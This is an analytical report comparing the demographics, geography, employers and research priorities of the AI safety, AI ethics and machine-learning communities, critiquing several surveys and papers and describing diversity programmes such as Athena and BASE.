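Men outnumber women in both AI safety and mainstream machine learning, and estimates of the share of women in each field overlap. The fields differ more clearly in where people work and who employs them. Machine-learning researchers are mostly academics spread across dozens of countries, while the staff of safety organisations work mainly in the United States and Britain, many of them for non-profits, a few companies or a government institute. People in AI ethics are harder to describe because most surveys count them with one of the other two groups.

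Mainstream machine learning research covers AI systems of every kind and mostly aims to make them more capable or useful. The three communities overlap, since safety and ethics researchers publish at machine-learning conferences and many work in the same university departments.

### The three communities side by side

Most of the machine-learning figures in the table come from two sources. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of people who had posted AI papers on arXiv, a website where researchers share work before publication. A University College London team ran it in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts publications and conference attendance, and uses a commercial database of AI authors and inventors. The conference figures for AI ethics come from Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller's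 *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. A cell is empty where none of these sources gives a separate figure for that community.

| | AI safety | AI ethics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's share | MATS, summer 2026 applicants who gave a gender: 31%. AE Studio, 2024 survey: at most 16% | | O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 survey: 18%. Stanford HAI, 2025 database, 21 countries: about 26.5% |
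| Countries | McAleese, 2025, technical staff by main office: United States 58%, Britain 24%, China 2% | | O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 survey, country of work: United States 25%, Britain 11%, China 8%. Stanford HAI, 2024 publications: China 18%, United States 7%, unknown 39% |
| Disciplines | McAleese, 2025, staff: technical 55%, policy and other non-technical 45% | | Stanford HAI, topic labels on 2024 publications: machine learning 37%, computer vision 22%, pattern recognition 11% |
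| Employers | McAleese, 2025, technical staff: AI Security Institute 8%, Anthropic 7%, METR 5% | | O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 survey: universities and research organisations 77%, companies and public sector 23% |
| Main venues | Conference tracker, 2019–2026: 2,328 papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | Roytburg and Miller, 2020–2025: 814 papers at FAccT and 535 at AIES, some of them on safety | Stanford HAI, 2025 attendance: NeurIPS 26,400, ICLR 11,000, CVPR 9,400 |

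FAccT and AIES are the main AI ethics conferences, but more than half of the 2,959 papers that Roytburg and Miller classed as purely on ethics came from general machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Their set includes only 1,349 papers from FAccT and AIES in total. FAccT is also much smaller than the general conferences, with about 630 attendees in 2025.

The best-known study of how Western the field of AI ethics is, *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri et al., 2023), examined where the participants in FAccT studies came from. In 84% of the papers it analysed, all the participants came from Western countries, and in 63% they all came from the United States. The study did not count the field's authors, but they may be similarly Western, since they probably recruit participants close to home.

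Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers as one group in *Studying People to Study AI*. In the sample, 47% worked in North America and 44% in Europe, and the other eight people worked elsewhere. Academics made up 71%, non-profit staff 19% and company staff 8%. The main research area was technical for 34%, sociotechnical (such as psychology or empirical work on fairness) for 28%, governance for 27% and philosophy or ethical theory for 11%. The team recruited mainly from people who had attended the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, so the sample partly reflects who goes to that conference. The team acknowledges that company researchers are underrepresented.

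### Are women 22% of the field?

People often say that women make up about 22% of the AI workforce. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* attributes the figure to a 2024 analysis by the think tank Interface and a 2021 article by Howard and Isbell. The article predates the analysis, so it must have taken the number from another source. The World Economic Forum had published the same figure in 2018, using LinkedIn data.

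Interface also used public professional profiles. Both counts therefore cover people whose profiles mention AI work, including engineers and managers as well as researchers. They are a reasonable guide to the AI workforce but not to who does research.

Counts of researchers put women's share on either side of 22%. In the London survey, 18% of respondents described themselves as women and 81% as men. In the database that Stanford HAI used, women's share in 2025 ranged from 17.5% in Japan to 32.3% in Saudi Arabia, and was 27.7% in the United States. The average for the 21 countries, which don't include China, is about 26.5% when weighted by their number of AI authors and inventors. Women's share had stayed flat in almost every country since 2010.

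O'Donovan and colleagues' survey let people describe their own gender, but few of those invited took part. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, while the 4,260 responses analysed come from 4.3% of the 99,516 people invited. Paying people does not seem to solve this. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, offered AI researchers the equivalent of $50 to answer a survey, and 6.2% of those who received the invitation did so. The database does not have this problem, but its male and female shares add up to 100% in every country, with nobody of unknown gender, which suggests that software assigned the genders, probably from names.

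Women therefore probably make up between about a sixth and a little over a quarter of machine-learning researchers. Their share of MATS's latest applicants is above that range, and their share in AE Studio's survey of LessWrong readers is at or below the bottom of it. Safety researchers who came through LessWrong are probably more male than machine-learning researchers as a whole, but recent applicants to the field probably are not.

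### Geography and employers

The safety organisations on McAleese's list are much more geographically concentrated than machine learning. The United States and Britain have 82% of the technical staff at these organisations but 36% of the machine learning authors in the London survey. The European Union has 29% of the surveyed authors and about 2% of the safety staff. Another 17% of the authors work in low- and middle-income countries, mostly China and India.

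The American share of machine learning is uncertain, partly because Stanford HAI could not assign 39% of 2024 publications to a country. Excluding them raises China's share from 18% to 29% and the American share from 7% to 12%. The London survey was in English, which probably explains why only 8% of its respondents worked in China. The United States still attracts more AI authors and inventors than it loses, but the net gain in 2025 was less than a tenth of its 2022 peak.

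Non-profits are much more important as employers in AI safety than in AI research as a whole. Academics produced 68% of the 2024 AI publications with a known affiliation, companies 11% and non-profits 5%. Counting publications understates the role of companies, which built over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025.

Machine-learning authors also have more formal education than people entering safety through fellowships. In the London survey, 71% had a doctorate, compared with 20% of the MATS alumni who answered a survey. Some of this gap reflects career stage, since the London survey sampled people who had already written papers.

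### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics are by looking at who writes papers together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning or AI generally, five cover language processing, and three specialise in ethics or in secure and trustworthy AI.

The researchers selected relevant papers first by keyword and then with a language model. In a trial on 225 papers, the keywords caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers but also let in many irrelevant ones. The model then screened the titles and abstracts of the 11,831 papers that passed the keyword search and kept 6,442. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions and agreed with 91% and 94% of them.

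Each paper's score is the share of its matched keywords that come from the safety list, from 0 for pure ethics to 1 for pure safety. A paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scores 0.75. Authors received scores in the same way, based on all their papers in the set.

Roytburg and Miller then drew a network linking people who had written a paper together. They found a homophily of 83.1%, meaning that 83.1% of the links joined people in the same group. Of the links involving a safety author, 73.5% led to another safety author, and the equivalent figure for ethics authors was 68.2%. These percentages imply that of every 100 links, about 47 joined two safety authors, 36 joined two ethics authors and 17 crossed between the groups. If people had chosen co-authors at random, about half of the links would have crossed.

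Roytburg and Miller found that the network was more divided than chance would explain. They compared it with two kinds of randomised network, running each test 1,000 times. In one, they kept the links but shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. In the other, they rewired the links at random but kept each author's number of links the same.

These tests don't address a more basic problem with the labels. A shared paper gives all its authors the same keywords, so co-authors would have similar labels even if people chose partners without regard to field. Shuffling the labels removes this effect from the random networks but not from the real one, so the comparison exaggerates the division between fields. Measuring by how much would require labels from another source, such as people's departments or their own descriptions of their work.

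It is also unclear how Roytburg and Miller treated mixed authors, those who had matched keywords from both lists. Of the 4,564 people in the network, 51% were mixed, 27% had matched only safety terms and 22% only ethics terms. Yet the three homophily figures are consistent only if every link is between members of two groups, with no third group for mixed authors. Someone who had matched only safety terms could not have written a paper with someone who had matched only ethics terms, because they would share its keywords. Roytburg and Miller therefore probably assigned mixed authors to the nearer side, though they do not explain this. If so, many of the people counted in the 83.1% figure have worked in both areas.

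A second network, which links papers that share an author, looks less divided. Its homophily is 71.2%, and fewer than half of the links that involve a safety paper connect it to another safety paper.

### How fragile are the links?

Roytburg and Miller also found that a few well-connected people appear on most of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers. In the abstract, they write that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections, but in the results they report on the top 5% of authors, who appear on 88.1% of the shortest chains.

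The figure remains high when the labels are shuffled (86.4%) or the links are rewired (77.0%). Any co-authorship network has a few people with very many co-authors, and short chains tend to run through them. The top 1% carry 58.0% of the chains, compared with 52.9% when the labels are shuffled, so most of the concentration is unrelated to safety and ethics.

The evidence that the exchange is fragile is weaker still. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the top 1% no longer carried any chains, and they took this as a sign that the exchange depends on a few individuals. But the same happened in both randomised networks.

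Safety and ethics authors are modestly separated. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors can reach each other within five steps, so a typical ethics researcher is a little closer to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. This suggests that ethics is a loose collection of small groups.

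The set of papers has no preprints, journal articles, company reports or forum posts, so it misses much of the work done in Berkeley and London. It also lacks the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML. Roytburg and Miller's author network excludes everyone with only one paper, which removed 78% of the authors, many of them presumably newcomers. The keywords are debatable too. "Explainability", "testing" and "validation" count as safety terms, so a paper that tests a method for reducing bias could score as partly safety.

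The study supports only the conclusion that conference authors tend to write with people who work on similar topics. It is hard to tell whether safety and ethics are unusually separate without a comparison, such as the same figure for computer vision and language processing. The study does not record anyone's gender, country, discipline or employer, so it cannot show whether the two groups differ in these respects.

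### How far do their concerns differ?

The dispute between safety and ethics is partly about priorities. Critics of AI safety argue that attention to human extinction diverts money and talent from work on harms that already affect marginalised groups. Critics of AI ethics reply that demands for justice are often too vague for an engineer to know what to change in a model. Both complaints are common in print, but the two 2026 surveys give a better idea of what ordinary researchers think.

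O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer up to three. Only 3% of researchers named existential risk. The most common worries were misuse by people with bad intentions (10.6%), careless or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). The team presents the 3% figure as a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative risks.

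Safety researchers study misuse as well as alignment and control. Deliberate misuse, existential risk, and the alignment and control of AI systems (4.0%) together account for up to 18% of answers. Bias, privacy and inequality, which are central topics in AI ethics, account for up to 12%. Mainstream researchers do not closely resemble either community.

The question also measures priorities rather than beliefs, since a person who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about unemployment. An earlier survey of 2,778 AI researchers asked for the probability of extinction or a similar disaster, and O'Donovan and colleagues object that this treats respondents as if they could foresee the future. Because the two questions measure different things, the answers to one cannot refute those to the other. The London answers date from mid-2024, and respondents' views may have changed since.

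The researchers' top three concerns from a list of possible harms were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. A separate survey of the British public had the same top three. But 87% of the researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or matched its risks, compared with 57% of the public. Nearly all the researchers wanted regulators to consider how AI affects different groups, and women felt this more strongly than men.

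Bo and colleagues asked specialists from four disciplines to rate how serious four risks were and how likely each was to have happened already: programmers losing their skills, the decline of less common languages, human extinction, and biased decisions in courts, hospitals and hiring. Respondents put both biased decisions and extinction in the high-risk group, but thought biased decisions far more likely to be happening now. Respondents from the four disciplines did not differ significantly in how serious they thought the risks were, but governance researchers rated the risks as more imminent than technical and sociotechnical researchers did.

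This agreement is weak evidence that published disputes exaggerate the divide. The survey's groups ranged from 10 to 32 people, so it could easily have missed real differences. People who attend a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together are also likely to be more sympathetic to the other side than those who don't.

The disciplines differed more over methods. Technical researchers valued studies with human participants less than sociotechnical researchers did, and they collaborated least with other areas. Cost is part of the reason. One interviewee said a computational paper costs under $1,000, while another had given up a study of people working with AI that would have cost about $300,000. Researchers who run experiments on models and those who interview the people affected therefore have little practical need to work together, even when they agree on what is dangerous.

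Concerns about status can also affect which methods researchers choose. A woman in a theoretical research group told Bo and colleagues that she avoided studies with human participants because her coworkers might think she was there only as a woman doing "woman" research. This is a single account, and the survey report gives no gender breakdown to compare it with. But if many women feel the same pressure, the choice of methods in technical groups may depend partly on who is in them.

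## Does the field's make-up decide which risks are studied?

AI safety researchers are mostly men, work mainly in the United States and Britain, and in many cases came to the field through effective altruism or LessWrong. Critics argue that this is why they worry more about rogue systems and engineered pandemics than about discrimination. For that to be true, people of different backgrounds would have to judge AI risks differently, and their judgements would have to influence what they work on. This explanation would also have to fit the facts better than others, such as what funders pay for, what companies need and what is easy to measure. So far there is fair evidence of small differences in judgement between men and women, little evidence on choice of topic, and almost none on race or nationality.

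### The critics' case

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine four activities that develop and spread its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads books such as *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job building language models, and reads the forums' safety papers in the evenings. By then, the student's moral convictions and factual beliefs about AI come from much the same people. Members carry these convictions and beliefs into companies, universities and policy bodies.

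Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left AI ethics and other neighbouring groups out of their analysis, so they have nothing to compare the community with. Most established research fields also have their own career advice and prizes. Ahmed and colleagues did find the community "still going strong" after the FTX Future Fund, which had put large sums into it in 2022, dissolved when FTX went bankrupt. This weakens the view that money alone explains the field's priorities, though the community did have other funders.

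Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models, and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. AGI would be a system as capable as people across most tasks. Gebru and Torres use the acronym "TESCREAL" for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they argue that the eugenicists' racism, sexism and class prejudice remain widespread among people trying to build AGI, who use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. Their criticism is therefore aimed mainly at the people building AGI, some of whom are safety researchers and many of whom disagree with safety researchers.

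The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, made a milder criticism in the journal *Science* in 2023. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar summarises it as a case against a narrow technical approach. They want more "sociotechnical" work, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. That would change the field's mix of disciplines, but not necessarily its mix of genders or nationalities.

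*Whose Safety?*, by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, focuses on race. They draw on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that modern Western thought treats the white bourgeois man as the standard human being. In their view, safety researchers who speak of protecting humanity mostly have this man in mind. But Silva and Oduro blame the field's intellectual roots more than the race of its current members.

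None of these critics makes a purely demographic argument. O'Donovan and colleagues, the London team that surveyed AI researchers, come closest. Before running the survey, they drew on feminist sociology to predict that marginalised groups of researchers would set different priorities, partly because of their different experience. If shared ideas, rather than demographics, are the main cause of the field's priorities, recruiting more women or more Kenyans through the same forums will change little, because the new recruits will already agree with the existing researchers.

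### What defenders reply

The usual reply is that a risk to everyone is not a concern of only one group. Silva and Oduro quote two well-known examples. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that once people are extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said he thought smarter machines replacing humans was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination.

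Extinction would spare no group, as defenders say, but that justifies putting it first only if it is likely enough. If it has a 5% chance, the expected toll is 400 million deaths, counting only the eight billion people alive today, and few other problems come close. If it has one chance in 100,000, the expected toll is 80,000, and discrimination in hospitals or courts could easily matter more. Nobody can measure this probability, so people rely on judgement, which their backgrounds might influence.

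Another reply is that who makes an argument has no bearing on whether it is sound. A forecast about AI isn't wrong because a wealthy Californian made it, or because some of the thinkers who influenced it were eugenicists. This is a good answer to Gebru and Torres if their history is meant to show that AI risk is imaginary, but a weaker answer to the complaint about priorities. When there are several real risks and only a few thousand people to study them, the choice among them depends on what those people care about, even if none of them has made a mistake.

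Defenders also point out that researchers in many countries worry about catastrophic risk. Senior Chinese scientists have signed statements about it, and the ILINA Program in Nairobi has chosen to work on it. These examples show that the concern exists outside Berkeley and London, but they are weak evidence of how common it is in China or Kenya, because people who sign such statements or join such programmes were already interested.

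### What 69,290 papers show

Silva and Oduro conducted the largest study of the field's subject matter. They collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 main-track papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, and had a language model assign each one to AI ethics, AI safety, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. In a second pass over the 8,374 papers in the ethics and safety classes, they dropped those that addressed the concern only in passing, which left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

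Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% over the period. Silva and Oduro expected that research on racial harm would not follow safety into the big machine-learning conferences, and said in advance that a rise in such research there would count against their hypothesis. No such rise occurred, and papers that focus on race stayed at 5–7% of ethics papers throughout. Of these 254 papers, 139 appeared at three ethics conferences that publish 2.5% of all the papers in the set.

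| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Rely on automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analyse the inside of models | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Design attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Study human participants | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | 0 papers | 77 papers (1.8%) |

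Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and six of those do so only because race is an attribute in a dataset.

Much of the gap in the table's first row follows from the definitions. Silva and Oduro define AI ethics as research on the harms that AI causes to people and groups, so most ethics abstracts mention such harms. The model also had instructions not to count catastrophic risk on its own as harm to people. An abstract warning that an AI system could help someone start a pandemic would count among the 89% of safety papers that mention no harm to people. The 11% is better read as the share of safety papers that also mention the kind of harm ethics researchers study.

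The coding rules also affect the findings on race, because they class work on social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treats it mainly as a frontier safety problem. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this makes part of their result true by construction. They therefore rely on three measures that they consider independent of the labels: how many safety papers mention race, which vocabulary each paper uses for racial harm, and where race-focused papers appear.

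The number of safety papers that mention race depends partly on how papers are classified, because a paper on racial stereotypes in a chatbot usually doesn't count as safety research. About 79 of the 254 race-focused papers deal with language models or other generative systems. If a different rule had placed all of them under safety, race-focused papers would make up about 3.5% of safety research, up from 0.1%, and about 4.2% of what remained in ethics. That is an extreme case, since a consistent rule would also move many papers on gender and other kinds of bias into safety.

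The vocabulary result is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the labels. Only three of the 254 papers describe racial harm as a safety problem. Where the papers were published doesn't depend on the labels either, though fairness conferences unsurprisingly attract papers on racial unfairness.

Silva and Oduro's best evidence comes from a handful of papers about safety techniques. Between 2020 and 2025, researchers found that filters for toxic language, classifiers for hate speech and alignment training can harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. Safety researchers build and recommend these tools, and by most definitions a tool that fails for some of its users has a safety problem. Yet the papers were published as ethics research, and none of the 2,182 safety papers is mainly about racial harm. In this case, at least, the division between the fields seems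 to have kept a technical problem from some of the people best placed to fix it.

Silva and Oduro conclude that severity does not decide what counts as a catastrophe, and that the line "follows whose harm is at stake". But they did not measure severity, so they cannot rule it out. They also did not count how often safety abstracts mention other groups, such as children or old people. If abstracts almost never mention them, the absence of Black communities is part of a more general absence of people from papers about models. Most importantly for the causal claim, Silva and Oduro did not record the authors' race, gender or country, so their study cannot connect what the papers cover to who wrote them.

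The measurements look reasonably reliable. A language model from another company agreed with 85% of the judgements about harm to people, and one of the researchers reviewed the 32 disagreements in the sample by hand and found the original label right in 25. However, the model saw only titles and abstracts.

### Do people of different backgrounds judge AI risks differently?

American surveys since the 1990s have repeatedly found that white men rate a wide range of hazards, from nuclear waste to pollution, as less dangerous than women and non-white people do. Psychologists call this the white male effect. Much of the effect comes from a minority of white men who trust authorities and dislike regulation, so it may depend more on outlook than on race or sex.

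The effect would lead a mostly white and male AI profession to play down dangers of every kind. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that AI researchers in general are wealthier than most people and tend to benefit from new technology, so they may produce more evidence of AI's benefits than of its harms. The paper relies on an analysis by Abeba Birhane and colleagues of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019, in which values related to technical performance were far more common than any others. The argument may hold for machine learning as a whole, but AI safety is the part of it that attracts people who are already alarmed, so the average white man's view of risk is a poor guide to the views of white men who choose to work on preventing disasters.

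The best evidence on AI researchers themselves comes from the London survey, which asked an open question about their main worry. Bias was named by 8% of women and 4% of men. Roughly 670 women and 3,000 men answered, so the difference is probably too large to be due to chance, even though the team compared men and women on dozens of topics.

The practical effect would still be small. If women had been half of the respondents instead of 18%, and women and men had each answered in the same proportions as before, the share of all researchers naming bias would have risen from about 4.5% to about 6%. The great majority of both women and men were more worried about something else.

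Beliefs about the technology made a bigger difference than gender did. Of the researchers who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. The second group was much more likely to worry about hype (10% against 2%). The first group was more likely to worry about privacy (5% against 2%), so people who expected very powerful AI still cared about ordinary harms.

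Women outside AI research do not seem especially concerned about bias. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) compares generative AI use among men and women who named various risks, and gives women's share of the people who named each risk.

| Risk | People who named it | Women among them |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of creativity | 1,496 | 57% |
| Harm to mental health | 490 | 57% |
| Terrorism | 965 | 56% |
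| Job losses | 1,864 | 54% |
| Loss of human agency | 1,400 | 51% |
| Loss of data privacy | 1,205 | 49% |
| Climate impact | 426 | 48% |
| Bias | 676 | 46% |

Women's share is lowest for bias and higher for terrorism and loss of human agency, which are closer to the concerns of AI safety. Among AI researchers, the pattern for bias is reversed. Perhaps women who work in a male profession notice unfairness more than other women do, or women who care about unfairness are more likely to enter the parts of AI research that deal with it. In either case, the interest in bias would not come from gender alone.

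*Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) measured how aware 139 students were of several AI risks and found no clear gender difference. Men and women had almost the same average for bias (3.35 and 3.39), though men scored higher on privacy (4.19 against 3.77). Computer science and data science students were clearly more aware of risks than other students, so field of study evidently mattered more than gender. But being aware of a risk is not the same as worrying about it, and the sample is too small to rule out a moderate gender difference.

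Field (2025) also looked at experts' knowledge in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts. He found two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an agent people may be unable to control. Only 21% of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced systems with very different goals will tend to share intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. Still, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Familiarity with the arguments may therefore explain some of the disagreement that critics attribute to background. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already fear AI are more likely to read about it. Field did the work on the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which trains people to work on these risks.

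The data on safety researchers are more limited. AE Studio found that women in its alignment survey were less in favour of "controlling" AI systems than men and more in favour of "coexistence" with them. At most 20 or so of its 125 respondents were women, so a few different answers could have changed the result. When a reader asked about cultural differences, AE Studio reported a statistically significant difference between respondents in urban or semi-urban places and those elsewhere. That is a poor substitute for nationality, because it groups a Berkeley resident with someone from Nairobi. A survey with so many questions will also produce a few such differences by chance.

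Surveys of experts include too few people from poorer regions to show how their views differ. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a typical example, surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk using the Delphi method, in which experts give their judgements, see a summary of the group's answers and then reconsider. Of the 211 people whose region it records, 79% were from North America or Europe, three were from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two were from Africa. With 71 women and 184 men, the study could detect a gender difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, but most of the differences described above are smaller than that.

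The London survey is a better source, since 714 of its respondents worked in low- and middle-income countries. O'Donovan and colleagues checked only whether researchers in Britain differed from the rest, and found no substantial difference. Comparing the 714 with the other respondents would be a simple test of whether researchers outside rich countries have different priorities. Most of the 714 worked in China or India, though, so the test would reveal little about researchers in Africa or Latin America.

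### Do these judgements guide what people work on?

Someone can worry about one problem and work on another because a supervisor suggested it or an employer paid for it. Most of the evidence concerns what people would like to study. The main example is that, among MATS applicants, men lean towards interpretability and women towards governance and cooperative AI. The interest in cooperative AI fits the preference for coexistence among women in AE Studio's survey. This is one of the few cases where a difference in opinion and a difference in chosen topic seem to match.

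People's opinions about AI risk may not have determined what they chose to study, since MATS attributed the gap between men and women to the fields they came from. A physicist may choose interpretability because it resembles physics, without having any view on which AI risk is worst. To separate the two explanations, MATS would need to compare men and women with the same degree, which its published comparison doesn't do.

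Applicants and mentors also had similar priorities, although the previous round's mentors had been far more heavily male than applicants. In summer 2024, both groups put research on understanding existing models first, methods for controlling AI next, and theory last. Applicants may have chosen priorities to match what they knew mentors were offering. But if gender had a large effect on priorities, the two groups should have disagreed more.

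An older study, published in 2019 by the British innovation foundation Nesta, links authors to topics more directly. Nesta reported that AI papers with at least one female author tended to be more applied and more often used words such as "fairness" and "health". The study came out before language models transformed the field, when hardly any conference papers dealt with safety in the sense used here. It also has the usual problem that women may have been more common in medical AI for reasons unrelated to their view of its risks.

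Selecting people by opinion could hide any effect of background. Applicants who ranked AI risks in the order MATS preferred were more likely to get a place in 2026, so the women and Kenyans who got in probably agreed with the men and Californians more than the women and Kenyans who were turned away did. A comparison of people already in the field would then find few differences, even if background influences judgement.

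The safety papers in Silva and Oduro's set suggest that even strong shared beliefs are a weak guide to what people publish. Interpretability, attacks on models and alignment training account for 72% of the 2,182 conference papers. Control, deception by models, tests for dangerous capabilities and biological risk, which deal more directly with catastrophe, together account for 28 papers, or 1.3%. Some work on these topics appears on forums instead, as much of Redwood Research's does. Many of the people who wrote the other papers may also fear catastrophe and see interpretability as a way to address it. Others are probably machine-learning researchers who never had that fear.

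### Could funders, companies or convenience explain the topics better?

The topics of safety papers have changed much faster than the people in the field. In Silva and Oduro's set of safety papers, the share aimed at understanding models fell from 56% in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while the share on attacking, testing and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. The 2020 figures come from just 34 papers, but the later trend is clear enough. Over roughly the second half of that period, the share of women among MATS applicants rose by a few percentage points. A change that slow can't explain the shift in topics, but the release of chatbots to hundreds of millions of people can, because it gave researchers systems to attack and companies a reason to want those systems defended.

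That doesn't fully explain why safety research left out discrimination during the same years, since chatbots also gave people new ways to study bias. Convenience is part of the reason. Almost 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, which let a doctoral student run an attack on an open model thousands of times and report the success rate. Showing how a system affects people in a hospital or a job centre takes participants, access to the institution and much more money. Researchers with computing skills but no such access tend to study what they can measure, whatever their gender or nationality. But bias in a model's answers is also easy to measure automatically, and 69% of ethics papers use such metrics, so convenience explains the lack of field studies better than the lack of work on race.

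Companies influence which risks are studied because they employ many safety researchers, publish the frameworks that define dangerous capabilities and control access to the models. Most respondents to the London survey agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting research priorities. Employers also seem to affect what people worry about. Almost nobody working at a company named the environment as a concern, compared with 2% of people at universities and research organisations. Employees who disagree with their company may not say so, and people who worry about the environment may avoid companies that build huge data centres.

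Few safety papers at the big conferences acknowledge philanthropic funding, so it explains less of the published research than many critics assume. It has much more influence on fellowships and non-profits, where a funder can decide which subjects have mentors. A fellow who wants to study police use of facial recognition but finds no mentor who works on it will either change topic or leave.

At present, tools, employers and funders explain the field's choice of topics better than demography does. They don't explain everything, because funders and company founders also have backgrounds and beliefs, and many of the field's funders came through the same communities as the researchers. Ahmed and colleagues could reply that ideas determine what gets funded. Testing that would require varying the funding while holding the ideas constant, or the reverse.

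### A study that could settle the question

A good study would start with people who have not yet entered the field. Several fellowships, including some in Africa, Asia and Latin America, could ask all their applicants to rank a list of AI risks that includes discrimination and surveillance as well as loss of control. The people choosing fellows could not be allowed to know who gave which answers, since applicants would otherwise write what they think selectors want. The questionnaire would also ask about gender, race, country of upbringing, degree subject, ties to effective altruism and familiarity with the main safety arguments. If a gap between men and women disappears among people with the same degree and the same knowledge of those arguments, gender is not its direct cause.

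To learn whether judgements guide choices, the researchers could then show each applicant pairs of imaginary projects and ask which they would take. Each project's subject, stipend, computing power and chance of publication would vary at random. The answers would show how much money or prestige people from each group would give up to work on the risk that worries them most. About 290 people per group would be enough to detect a difference if one group picked a subject 20% of the time and another picked it 30% of the time. MATS alone had 430 women among the summer 2026 applicants who gave their gender. Comparisons by race or region would need several programmes to pool their applicants, probably over a few years.

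Hypothetical choices commit people to nothing, so the study would need to follow the same people for perhaps five years, including those who were not selected. Coders who did not know who wrote each piece would classify everything these people published, including forum posts. They would record separately who suffers the harm, how many people it could affect and how it comes about. This would avoid a rule that classifies harm to groups as ethics, and let the researchers test Silva and Oduro's claim about severity directly.

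The effect of funders is the hardest part to isolate, and measuring it would take an experiment. A foundation could give some successful applicants, chosen at random, a grant for any project on the harms of AI, and give the rest the same amount for projects on its usual list. If people of different backgrounds choose different subjects with the unrestricted grant but similar ones with the restricted grant, the foundation's list has been hiding the influence of background. If their choices are similar under both, making the field more diverse would probably do little to change which risks it studies.

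Much of this would take money and time, but the first step would not. MATS already asks applicants for their gender, race, education and research interests, and asks them to rank AI risks. It would only have to repeat the ranking question anonymously after filling its places, and publish the results by group.

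## What have diversity programmes tried, and have they worked?

AI safety has only a few programmes meant to bring in under-represented groups, and they are young and short of money. The best known are Athena, a mentorship programme for women in alignment, and the fellowship run by Black in AI Safety and Ethics (BASE). Both found plenty of willing fellows, but neither has shown that they got further than they would have without the programme.

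The table sorts programmes by what they try to change.

| What changes | Method | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Who hears of the field | Hackathons, networks | Women in AI Safety Hackathon, Global South AI Safety Hackathon |
| Who can afford to enter | Stipends, travel money, part-time remote courses | Cooperative AI fellowship in Cape Town, BASE |
| Who is selected | Separate places, anonymous review | Athena, BASE, partly blinded review at MATS |
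| Who stays | Mentors, a community of peers, help with finding a job | Athena |

### Athena

Claire Short, a former MATS fellow, opened Athena to women and people of other marginalised genders with some research or technical experience. The first round began in early 2024 with a week together in Oxford, followed by two months of remote work with an established researcher. Fellows could get help with travel costs. The plan for the next round was an hour a week with a mentor, half what the median MATS fellow got in winter 2023–24.

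In *Announcing Athena*, Short (2023) listed obstacles that women in the field may face, including bias, isolation, family duties and unwanted romantic approaches from colleagues. She also argued that diverse teams produce better ideas, that women do well in all-women courses, and that governments will need a wider range of expert advisers.

A forum reader checked her sources and found them weak. She had claimed that women in an all-women software course outperformed all-male groups, but the study she cited covered one project team of seven women. Another study covered 74 women, who mainly reported that they liked their programme. Neither study had a control group, and in both the researcher took part in the activity. A magazine article on the benefits of female scientists discussed topics such as how drugs and seat belts affect women, which the reader thought had little bearing on interpretability.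 The reader would have accepted the simpler argument that some women prefer women-only programmes.

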